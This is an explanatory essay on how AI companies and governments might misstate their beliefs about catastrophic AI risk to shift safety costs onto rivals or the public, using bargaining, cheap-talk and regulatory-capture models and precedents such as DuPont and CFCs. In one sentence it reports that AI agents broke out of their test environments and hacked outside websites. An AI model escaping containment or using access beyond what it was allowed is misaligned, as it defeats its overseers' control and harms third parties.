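# Strategic Misrepresentation of Catastrophic AI Risk Beliefs to Shift Safety Burdens

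## What does it mean to misrepresent beliefs about catastrophic AI risk?

Strategic misrepresentation of catastrophic AI risk means giving others a false picture of how dangerous one thinks advanced AI is, or of what one could do about it, in order to change who bears the burden of safety. The parties are mostly companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and governments that regulate these companies or compete with one another. A party's held belief is what it thinks the risk is, and its stated belief is what it says the risk is. Understatement means stating less concern than one holds, and overstatement means stating more. Either can benefit a party, depending on who would bear the burden of safety if others believed the statement.

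Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an advanced AI system causes harm on a very large scale, either because people use it as a weapon or because its operators lose control of it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Many people who debate the risk mean something far larger, up to human extinction, so two parties can give different probabilities simply because they are talking about different events.

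### What safety costs, and who pays

A safety burden is the money, delay, lost revenue and lost freedom of action that a safety rule or agreement imposes on a party. Some of it is testing, security and paperwork. A 2025 California law requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, and secures its unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

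Audits are another part of the safety burden, and so far a light one. Six American companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

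Delay could be a far larger burden. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that divide their computing power among serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them safer. In the baseline scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research would stretch that to 69 months. Gan's inputs are illustrative, not estimates, but the result suggests that a rule on speed could postpone products by more than four years. Pausing a training run is a smaller sacrifice of the same kind. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, an OpenAI spokesperson said the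 company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

Who bears these safety burdens depends a good deal on how a law is drafted. California's law covers developers whose training runs use more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its findings mention the wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Changing either threshold would change which firms bear the burden. An international agreement can also shift burdens to foreign competitors, and taxpayers bear them when a government agency does the testing. If nobody takes on the burden of safety, the people harmed bear the consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little reason to prevent them.

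### Safety as a public good

In economics, a public good is something, such as a stable climate, that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others (it is non-rivalrous) and that nobody can be prevented from enjoying (it is non-excludable). Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company that spends a year making its models safer protects its own customers, its rivals' shareholders and the citizens of other countries, but it alone pays for the work. Each party therefore has a reason to free-ride, enjoying the safety that others pay for while contributing less than its share.

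In Gan's setting, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business. If one lab's extra speed adds a probability *h* of catastrophe, and each of *N* labs has an amount *W* at stake, the industry's expected loss rises by *N* × *h* × *W*, but the lab that sped up counts only *h* × *W*. With three labs, it ignores two thirds of the expected loss it causes the industry, and neither figure includes losses to anyone else. One lab's restraint also achieves much less than a rule binding all of them, because the others slow down only part of the way.

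Labs hurry partly because they free-ride on a shared danger and partly because they are competing for a commercial prize. Gan compares the probability of catastrophe when labs race with the probability under a common rule, and attributes 65 percent of the gap to this competition when the danger at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent when that danger is 25 percent. A company may want its rivals to bear safety costs because it fears a catastrophe and would like someone else to prevent it, or because it wants to win, and its lobbying can be identical in either case.

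Self-interest alone may slow a firm down if the shared danger is large enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop, knowing that a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. It compares two simple patterns, one in which both firms race and one in which both hold back. When the hazard is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels either pattern is, and when the hazard is high only restraint is. A firm's estimate of the danger therefore seems very useful to its competitors, because it indicates how much safety the firm would pay for if nobody else did.

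### Why a held belief is private information

Private information is something one party knows about itself that others cannot observe directly. Its place in bargaining theory owes much to *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon, which asks why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each could instead fight a war that costs it $20 and gives it an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if each state is certain it would win, war seems worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could in principle correct the mistake by comparing what they know. Fearon argues that they often don't because each has an incentive to misrepresent its strength or its willingness to fight, which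 makes honest disclosure hard to get and hard to recognise.

AI companies also have private information when they settle who will test, who will wait and who will pay. Some of it is evidence, such as internal test results and the abilities of unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The rest is the judgement they draw from the evidence. Inspection can't reveal this judgement directly, because two people can read the same test report and reach very different views of the danger.

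People within a company or government may also disagree about the risk. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned and called for a pause in AI development. ABC News observed that his aims might not match those of the companies that were publicising their own caution at the time. The most useful definition of an organisation's belief is the estimate its decision-makers act on. Internal dissent is some evidence of that estimate, but not proof.

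### Four forms of misrepresentation

A misrepresentation is a statement chosen to give others a false picture of what the speaker believes, can afford or can agree to. The simplest kind misstates how concerned the speaker is. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) cites oil companies as a precedent, because they dismissed public worry about fossil fuels and the climate "despite knowing better". A company that privately thinks the danger is slight could also warn of disaster, hoping for a rule that will hurt its competitors.

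A party may instead be candid about the danger but exaggerate the burden of compliance. For example, a developer that could run a required test in two weeks might tell a legislature that it would take six months. Outsiders would struggle to catch this, partly because it is unclear what counts as a safety expense. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety work also advances a model's capabilities, so a company could report the full cost of research it wanted to do anyway as safety spending.

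A government can also falsely claim that it is unable to agree. A negotiator might say that her country's parliament would never ratify a limit on training runs, even though its leaders have told her privately that they would. Such claims are effective because they are sometimes true. Fearon recalls the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War. The two candidates could in theory have taken turns as king, but the arrangement would have been unworkable at home.

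Finally, a party can misrepresent a rival's attitude. For example, a company might argue against a domestic rule by claiming that everyone in China has rejected an AI slowdown, while knowing that opinion there is more mixed. Sheehan and Zhuang, in the Carnegie Endowment article *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, report scepticism rather than rejection in Chinese technology and policy circles, along with official pushback. The company would be misstating its own belief about Chinese opinion, making restraint look pointless.

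None of these requires a literally false statement. The 1987 prospectus for the Channel Tunnel described 10 percent as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, and the tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, argue that the figure described the best possible outcome, and that the deception lay in letting investors think it was the likely one. A developer could mislead readers in the same way by reporting a safety test result from the most favourable conditions and leaving them to generalise.

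### Disagreement, self-deception and changes of mind

A statement can be wrong, and convenient for the speaker, without being a misrepresentation. California law, for example, forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

Sincere disagreement is the most common innocent explanation. Fearon allows that real analysts can disagree because emotional commitments bias them and because complicated problems lead them to different conclusions from the same facts, although in theory perfectly rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. AI risk is among the most complicated problems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts on the top misconception about catastrophic risk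 ("P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe). One answered that people rule it out as impossible, while another wrote that the current approach does not lead to general AI at all. Survey answers don't shift safety burdens onto anyone, so there is little reason to read replies like these as bargaining.

Self-deception is harder to distinguish from lying because it serves the speaker's interests just as well. An executive whose fortune depends on a technology may sincerely come to believe it is safe. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) distinguishes the two by intent, treating optimism bias as self-deception and strategic misrepresentation as deliberate, though both produce the same bad forecasts.

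The most serious attempt by outsiders to tell honest error from lying comes from construction. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86 percent of projects and were 28 percent above forecast on average across all projects. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years. The researchers argued that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true figure and shrink with experience, and that a whole profession would surely not stay naively optimistic for 70 years. They concluded that lying fitted the data best, but conceded that they had not conclusively proved it, since proof would require knowing what the forecasters intended. Their closest evidence on intent came from interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which planners and engineers said they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their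 superiors.

The statistical argument has a gap. If governments tend to build the projects with the lowest estimates, a disproportionate share of existing projects will have been underestimated, even if every forecaster was honest. A similar selection effect may apply to AI companies, since people who think the technology is uncontrollable are presumably less inclined to found a company to build it. People in the industry who say the risk is low could therefore sincerely believe it.

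The method is harder to apply to AI, because a finished railway's final cost can be compared with the forecast, but a stated probability of a catastrophe that has not happened cannot be checked against an outcome. Construction research offers at best a rule of thumb. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that deliberate distortion is likely to be the main source of bias in big projects with high strategic stakes and close attention from top management, though cognitive bias is probably present too. Frontier AI fits that description, which is a reason to look for misrepresentation but cannot show whether it occurred in any particular case.

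People also change their minds, sometimes quickly and for good reasons. In the months before September 2026, AI agents from leading labs broke out of their test environments and hacked into outside websites. A developer that called the risk remote in 2024 and grave after those incidents might have changed its mind because of them.

### Reading a changed statement

A change in what a company or government says about AI risk has three possible explanations. Its belief may have changed. It may be emphasizing a different part of the same belief for a new audience, as when a chief executive speaks sincerely to investors about revenue and to legislators about danger. Or it may have misreported its belief in either the earlier or the later statement.

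A motive to warn about catastrophic AI risk does not by itself show whether a company is worried. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be privately worried or unworried. A worried company would issue a public warning nine times in ten, and an unworried company with nothing to gain would do so one time in ten. A warning then shifts the odds to nine to one that the company is worried. Now suppose an unworried company has enough to gain that it would also warn nine times in ten. The odds stay at one to one after a warning, so the warning is not evidence either way.

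An Associated Press story in September 2026 reported warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI alongside their companies' coming stock market listings and the midterm elections. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms already occurring, such as the use of AI in warfare. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's pointed to the paused training. All of the alleged motives could be real and the warnings could still be sincere, so motive alone doesn't establish misrepresentation. The replies deserve some weight, because a position held for years doesn't need a recent motive to explain it and pausing a training run is a bigger sacrifice than giving a speech, but neither reply shows what the executives believe.

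Better evidence would be an internal document that gives a different estimate of the risk from a public statement made in the same weeks. Conflicting private and public answers to the same question would be nearly as good, as would conduct that makes little sense for anyone who held the stated belief. However, a company can fear a technology and still build it if it expects a more careless rival to do so otherwise.

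## When does it pay to understate the risk, and when to overstate it?

A party gains by understating the risk when the concern it expresses determines how much it pays for safety, and by overstating the risk when that concern helps bring about a rule that mostly costs others. Two bills can give the same company both incentives in the same year.

### When stated concern sets the price

Suppose two developers, A and B, are considering a joint safety programme that costs 60 and would remove a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe would cost A 6,000 and B 4,000, so the programme is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. An organiser asks each developer to report how much it values the programme. If the reports add up to at least 60, the programme goes ahead and the developers split the cost in proportion to their reports.

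If both tell the truth, A pays 36 and nets 24, while B pays 24 and nets 16. If A instead claims that the chance of catastrophe is only half a percent, it reports 30. The reports then total 70, which is still enough for the programme to go ahead, but A pays only 25.7 and nets 34.3, while B pays 34.3 and nets 5.7. A has shifted 10.3 of the cost onto B by halving its stated estimate of the risk.

B has the same temptation. If A reports 30 and B reports 20, the total of 50 is less than the programme's cost of 60, so the programme fails and both get nothing from a project worth 100 to them.

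Each party wants to report the lowest value that still lets the programme go ahead. If B honestly reports 40, A's best report is 20, which nets it 40. Any pair of reports that adds up to exactly 60 is stable, as long as neither party reports more than its true value, because a lower report would stop the programme and a higher one would raise the reporter's share. But A prefers to report 20 while B reports 40, and B prefers to report 0 while A reports 60. Neither knows how low the other will go, so their reports can easily total less than 60.

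A different payment rule can reverse A's incentive without changing A's beliefs. Suppose the programme costs 110 but is worth only 100 to the two of them combined, 60 to A and 40 to B. They would split the cost equally whatever they report, and the programme goes ahead if their reports total at least 110. Honest reports total 100, so it would not go ahead. But A's share of the cost would be only 55, so A gains by overstating the programme's value to it as 70. The programme then goes ahead, and A gains 5 while B loses 15, a combined loss of 10.

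Subsidies can also reward overstatement. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide computing power between performance and safety, and examines whose computing a government should subsidise. It calls a developer safety-conscious if the developer believes safety is expensive to achieve. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually makes a disaster less likely, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes a disaster more likely. The model assumes that everyone knows what everyone else believes. If a government instead had to ask developers what they believe, every developer would have a reason to claim great concern, and the government could end up subsidising the wrong one.

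### When the rule costs a rival more

Suppose a legislature is considering a licence for advanced AI development that would cost a leading firm 10 and a smaller rival 25. That is slightly more than the rival's business is worth, so it would close. Its exit would be worth 20 to the leader in extra customers and higher prices. The leader therefore gains 10 from the rule even if it thinks there is no risk, and since legislators are unlikely to require a licence for an activity they think is harmless, it has a reason to call the danger grave. The rival gains by calling the risk imaginary. Even if it were privately worried and valued the added safety at 15, it would lose more from the licence than it gained.

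If the leader's warning is too strong, legislators might order a pause that costs the leader 100. If they do so with probability *p*, the leader's expected gain from the warning is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is negative when *p* exceeds 1/11. A firm that wants to burden its rivals should therefore describe a danger serious enough to justify a licence but manageable by firms like itself.

Supporting a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself is a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells cheaply to drive competitors out, losing money now in the hope of profits later. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable at once, because a rival with higher costs soon cuts its output, and the large firm benefits even if the rival stays in business. They gave the example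 of a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. A rule that raises everyone's costs still benefits the dominant firm if it pushes up the market price by more than that firm's average cost. If demand itself does not change, this happens when

(rise in the fringe's marginal cost) ÷ (rise in the dominant firm's average cost) > 1 + *d* / [*s*(1 − *m*)]

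where marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, *d* and *s* measure how strongly customers and fringe firms respond to price, and *m* is the dominant firm's market share. With *d* = 1, *s* = 2 and half the market, the rule must raise the fringe's costs more than twice as much as the dominant firm's. With three quarters of the market the ratio rises to three, because the fringe is then so small that squeezing it does less to the price. A firm with a few strong competitors may thus have more to gain from a burdensome rule than a near-monopolist has.

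A firm's support for regulation also depends on the kind of cost it imposes. The economists Macedoni and Weinberger write in *ProMarket* that a $500,000 compliance bill could bankrupt a company with $2 million in revenue but would be trivial for a very large one. They predict that large firms will favour rules with fixed costs like this, while firms of every size will resist costs that rise with each unit sold. They trained an algorithm to classify more than 20,000 American lobbying reports as for or against regulation. Holding capital constant, firms at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive rules than firms at the 25th. The link was strongest in concentrated industries and those where compliance costs are mostly fixed.

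European privacy law provides some evidence on who pays for regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the average costs of the General Data Protection Regulation were modest, with one estimate of a 2.1 percent fall in technology firms' profits. It also reports that these costs fell on small firms and that the resulting market concentration benefited large ones.

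Legislators can avoid this by confining the heaviest duties to the largest developers, as California did with its revenue threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for such a limit partly on the ground that these companies can absorb the cost. In the licensing example, exempting the smaller rival would leave the leader paying 10 without the gain from its rival's exit. The leader would then have a reason to play down the danger, while the rival could warn about it at no cost to itself. Public pressure can also weigh more heavily on established companies, even without a law. In *Safety vs. Performance* (2024), a theoretical study of competition between AI models, incumbents suffer more reputational damage than newcomers if their models violate safety objectives, which makes it easier for newcomers to enter the market.

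A subsidy might also protect small firms. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to require government approval for the largest AI projects, suggests using applicants' fees to support small firms and new entrants. This support would weaken the leader's motive for overstating the risk, but it would also give applicants a reason to look small.

### Companies that changed sides

In climate policy, some companies' positions have followed their costs. In 2004 Colorado's voters approved a renewable energy standard that the utility Xcel Energy had opposed. Xcel then found that the standard hurt its competitors' older gas plants far more than its own, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one. Kennard describes this case in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) and finds that firms were significantly more likely to lobby for the carbon-trading bill that the US House of Representatives passed in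 2009 if their competitors expected high costs. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which had secured long-term supplies of hydroelectric power, supported the bill. Its competitor Noranda, which relied on coal-fired electricity, threatened to move to Mexico. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2026) finds a similar pattern among US-listed firms. Those that lobby against climate policy have more carbon-intensive businesses, and those that lobby for it show more green innovation.

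These studies measure support for rules, and a firm can support a rule for selfish reasons without saying anything false about the danger. The chemical company DuPont is a closer match because it made claims about the danger itself. In the 1970s DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It told Congress and regulators that it was safe to delay any restrictions for two or three years while scientists resolved the uncertainties. In 1986 it supported international limits. By then CFCs were earning little, and DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont's economic interests helped shape the international rules that followed.

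But the evidence had changed too. British scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and the following year DuPont's own scientists concluded that growing production would cause significant ozone loss. DuPont's interests and the evidence shifted in the same direction at about the same time, so we can't tell from the reversal alone which of its statements, if any, misrepresented its beliefs.

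### Bootleggers and Baptists

Burdensome rules often have both sincere and selfish supporters. The economist Bruce Yandle gave this alliance its usual name in 1983, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support the same laws because the closures shut down their legal competitors for a day. Yandle argued that many regulations come from such alliances, in which a public concern gives politicians a respectable reason to do something that also enriches a particular group.

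The two groups disagree about the details. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) points out that a bootlegger wants a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking. Its best example is a 1977 American law that required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive devices that clean the exhaust, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal, because their competitors lost the advantage of a cleaner product. A limit on emissions would have let plants comply by buying the cleaner coal.

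The R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies the theory to AI and casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. This doesn't establish that AI companies are the bootleggers, which would require evidence about the companies themselves. The theory also doesn't imply that companies lie more often by overstating risk than by understating it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. The experts worried mainly that companies would secure weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that overemphasised certain goals. A company seeking either of the first two outcomes has reason to understate the risk.

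A self-interested supporter doesn't make a rule bad. In the licensing example, the rule costs the two firms at most 35 between them, plus whatever customers lose from weaker competition. Whatever its supporters' motives, the rule is probably worth having if it spares the public an expected loss of 200, and bad if it spares them only 5. The economist Thomas Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), judged that the environmental benefits of phasing out CFCs probably outweighed any loss of competition, although DuPont gained more than any other firm in the industry. He added that DuPont's voluntary promise in 1988 to stop making CFCs was useful to regulators because it indicated that substitutes were affordable. A supporter's selfish motive is a better reason to check a rule's details, especially who is exempt and which methods of compliance count, than to dismiss the danger.

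### What differs for governments

A company has to persuade a legislature to burden its rivals, whereas a government can write the rule itself and aim it at foreigners. Export controls are the most direct method. By blocking sales of advanced chips abroad, a state can slow foreign developers without slowing its own. This gives it a reason to overstate the danger of AI in foreign hands and understate the danger at home, though the two claims may be hard to reconcile if the systems are similar.

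According to the political scientist David Vogel, whose argument Kennard summarises, countries that adopt environmental standards early can also export them by restricting access to their markets, which benefits their own firms. The CFC case shows why a government that has acted alone wants others to follow. US producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market after the US banned CFCs in spray cans, because European governments declined to copy the ban.

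A treaty's terms can shift burdens from one country to another. A treaty that froze every country's AI at its present level would preserve the leader's advantage, while a single ceiling above the present frontier would give the others time to catch up. In the negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the European Union resisted letting the United States meet its target cheaply by buying emission credits abroad. Yandle concluded that the EU was trying to raise a rival's costs. But he inferred this motive from the effect, and the EU could have taken the same position because it sincerely feared that purchased credits would replace real cuts.

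Governments usually cannot eliminate their rivals, so a cautious state has to live with the choices of a reckless one. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models players who each decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but the least restricted version determines the risk for everyone. In any pure-strategy equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, and the level they can sustain depends only on the player most willing to risk catastrophe to win. A cautious state therefore achieves little by advertising its own caution. It would do better to convince the most reckless state that the danger is greater than it thinks, which is a reason to overstate the risk. A state that hopes to be paid for restraint has a reason to understate it, since looking unconcerned may increase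 the payment.

### Other reasons for saying the same thing

A company may talk about catastrophic risk for reasons unrelated to who bears the burden of safety. Investors may hear a warning as evidence that the technology is powerful. Customers may prefer a supplier that seems careful, and some engineers may want to work for one. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a study of how organisations communicate, observes that Anthropic emphasises potentially catastrophic risks, presents its own safety frameworks as models for the industry, and urges governments to regulate. A company could just as naturally say these things to recruit, to sell, to burden its rivals, or because it was worried. Companies also have reasons to stay silent, such as the fear that an admitted risk will be used against them in a lawsuit.

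The motives sometimes predict different behaviour. A company that sells itself as unusually safe would stand out less if the law made every competitor equally safe, so it might prefer voluntary standards. It would also probably keep promoting its message to customers and recruits when no bill is pending. A company that wants to burden its rivals needs mandatory standards and would probably care a great deal about who they cover. We would also expect it to direct its warnings mainly at the people who write the rules.

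The distinction is not perfect, because supporting a rule can also be good advertising. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program suggests that companies opposing the loosening of American fuel economy and methane rules may have done so because they had lower compliance costs than competitors and because they wanted a green image. Macedoni and Weinberger tried to separate such motives by accounting for firms' lobbying expenditure, research intensity, and environmental and social ratings, and the link between firm size and support for regulation remained just as strong. But their result is about the average American firm that lobbies, so it can't show the motive of any one AI developer.

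### What each party would say under each rule

The table below shows how each party would be expected to misstate the risk if its only motive were to shift safety burdens. It assumes that listeners give a party's statements at least some weight, which they may not. Followers are companies behind the frontier. Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so they cannot recall a model or monitor all its uses, and a licence that required either could end their business model. Leading states are home to the most capable developers, and lagging states are trying to catch up.

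| Rule | Leading developers | Followers | Open-weight developers | Leading states | Lagging states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint programme, with costs split by stated concern | Understate | Understate | Understate | Understate | Understate |
| National licence with the same fixed cost for every developer | Overstate | Understate | Understate | Understate if foreign firms escape it | Overstate, so that leading states adopt it |
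| National duties for the largest developers only | Understate | Overstate if exempt | Overstate if exempt | Understate | Overstate |
| Treaty with one capability ceiling for all | Understate | Overstate | Overstate if well below the ceiling | Understate | Overstate |
| Treaty freezing each party at its present level | Overstate | Understate | Understate | Overstate | Understate |
| Export controls by a leading state (developers based there) | Overstate the foreign danger | Overstate the foreign danger | Understate if controls could cover published weights | Overstate the foreign danger | Understate |
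| Safety standard for access to a lagging state's large market | Overstate if they can comply cheaply | Understate | Understate | Understate | Overstate |
| Subsidy for developers that profess concern | Overstate | Overstate | Overstate | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

The most useful comparisons are between rules that reverse a party's incentive while its evidence stays the same. If a leading developer warned of catastrophe while legislators considered requiring every developer to have a licence, then called the same risk remote a month later when legislators proposed duties for only the largest firms, burden-shifting would be a good explanation. It would be harder to explain the developer's behaviour that way if it had issued the same warning in both months.

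The predictions are least certain for leading developers. Macedoni and Weinberger found that among firms of similar size, those with heavy physical investments tend to oppose regulation, because their existing facilities and equipment are expensive to adapt. Frontier developers are large, which should make them favour rules that impose fixed costs, but many also depend on enormous investments in data centres that could sit idle if training were limited.

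## Can anyone believe what an interested party says about risk?

A false statement about risk can shift a burden only if somebody believes it. Speeches and interviews about AI risk are mostly cheap talk, meaning statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker, bind nobody and can't be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that listeners shouldn't ignore such statements for that reason, because the listener's response can hurt the speaker badly, and a speaker who shares enough of the listener's interests loses by misleading them.

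Their example is a firm deciding whether to give Sally, a new employee, a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the firm can take her word for it. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, and the firm learns nothing from the claim. AI developers are probably somewhere in between. A developer would not want a regulator to misjudge risk so badly that a disaster shut down the industry, but it would often prefer somewhat lighter rules than the regulator would choose.

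### A laboratory reports to a regulator

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an informed party can credibly say when its interests only partly match the listener's. Suppose a lab knows how risky its new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The lab sends a message, and the regulator then chooses how strict its rules will be, on the same scale. The regulator wants strictness to match the risk, so it sets strictness equal to the risk it expects after hearing the message. The lab wants strictness to be 0.1 lower than the risk. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants. Both sides know all of this, except that only the lab knows the risk.

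Honest reporting of exact risk levels can't last. If the regulator took reports at face value, a lab with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the strictness it wants. A regulator who expected this would add 0.1 to every report, so the lab would report 0.4 instead, and so on.

Vague messages can survive, because the only lie they allow may be too big to be tempting. Suppose the lab says only whether the risk is below or above some cutoff *c*. After "below", the regulator expects a risk halfway between 0 and *c*, so it sets strictness at *c*/2. After "above", it sets strictness at (1 + *c*)/2. A lab whose risk is exactly *c* must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise labs just to one side of the cutoff would lie. That lab wants strictness of *c* − 0.1, which must therefore lie midway between the regulator's two responses:

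*c* − 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = *c*/2 + 0.25

This gives *c* = 0.7. The regulator responds to "below 0.7" with strictness of 0.35 and to "above 0.7" with strictness of 0.85.

A lab with a risk of 0.8 wants strictness of 0.7. If it tells the truth, it gets 0.85, which is 0.15 too strict. If it lies, it gets 0.35, which is 0.35 too lax even for the lab, so it tells the truth. A lab with a risk of 0.65 wants 0.55. It also does better by telling the truth, because it then gets 0.35, which is closer to what it wants than the 0.85 it would get by lying.

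A third message would not work. The indifference condition at each cutoff makes each band of risk narrower than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Three bands that add up to 1 would have widths of about 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07, and no band can have a negative width. Dean (2017) derives the general formula in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides. An equilibrium with *N* messages requires 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* to be less than 1, where *b* is the bias. A bias of 0.05 allows at most three messages, and a bias of 0.1 allows at most two.

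With two messages, the cutoff is 0.5 + 2*b*, which reaches 1 when the bias *b* is 0.25. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the lab never says "above", however high the risk, so the regulator learns nothing from the lab and sets strictness at 0.5 whatever it hears.

The lab also suffers from the regulator's distrust. Its average loss is about 0.041 in the two-message equilibrium, but would be only 0.010 if it could commit to reporting the exact risk. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, points out that an informed party can be worse off when it cannot make such a commitment. A lab could therefore benefit from a rule that rewards truthful reports, or from evidence that the regulator can check, even though it wants lighter rules.

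At every level of bias, the model also has an equilibrium in which the lab talks at random and the regulator ignores it. Farrell and Rabin find this implausible when the parties share a language and some interests. People usually start from the literal meaning of a statement, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

### Why a warning can count for more than a reassurance

Before hearing anything, the regulator expects a risk of 0.5. A warning from the lab that wants light rules raises this to 0.85, while a reassurance lowers it only to 0.35. The reassurance has less effect because the lab gives it at 70 percent of risk levels, including some quite dangerous ones.

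The results reverse for a lab that wants strictness to be 0.1 *higher* than the risk, perhaps because the rules would hurt its rivals more. The cutoff falls to 0.3, and the regulator sets strictness at 0.15 after a reassurance and 0.65 after a warning. The reassurance is now the stronger evidence, because this lab would prefer to give a warning.

How much weight a company's warning deserves can therefore depend on the rule under discussion. A leading developer's warning is strong evidence when the rule would burden only the largest firms, and weaker evidence, but still evidence, when the rule would force smaller rivals to close.

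This requires the regulator to know which way the company leans and by how much, which is difficult when the company has mixed motives. A warning from such a company is weaker evidence than one from a company that clearly wants light rules. Some companies may also have too much at stake to say anything informative. If a licensing requirement would end an open-weight developer's business, the developer may call its models safe at almost any level of risk.

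### Investors, regulators and rivals in the same audience

A chief executive's statement about AI risk reaches more than one audience, and each may respond differently. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that an extra audience can make a speaker either more honest or less honest. Suppose a lab's model is either dangerous or safe. The regulator will impose heavy rules if it believes the model is dangerous, while investors will pay more for the lab's shares because they take danger as a sign of power. The table uses invented numbers to show the lab's gain from telling the truth instead of lying.

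| The model is actually | Regulator alone | Investors alone | Both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Safe | +3 | −2 | +1 |

In private, the lab would tell the regulator that a dangerous model is safe and tell investors that a safe model is dangerous, so neither audience could believe it. In public, where both hear the same claim, these temptations pull in opposite directions and the lab does best by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It depends on the lab's stakes being different for safe and dangerous models. In the example, light rules are worth more to the lab when its model is safe, because a dangerous model might cause an accident that the lab has to pay for.

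A public audience can also make a lab lie when it would have been honest in private. Suppose the lab wants the regulator's help in securing a dangerous model and gains 1 by being honest with it in private. If news of the danger would frighten investors and make the lab lose 4, it will lie in public, so a confidential report would be more informative than a press release. Farrell and Gibbons make a similar point about treaty negotiations, which could turn into empty posturing if every statement were public.

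Rivals are a third audience. A lab might tell a competitor that a line of research is dangerous to slow the competitor down, so the competitor has little reason to believe a private warning. A public warning could be more credible if the lab would be honest with the regulator anyway and cares more about the regulator's response than the competitor's.

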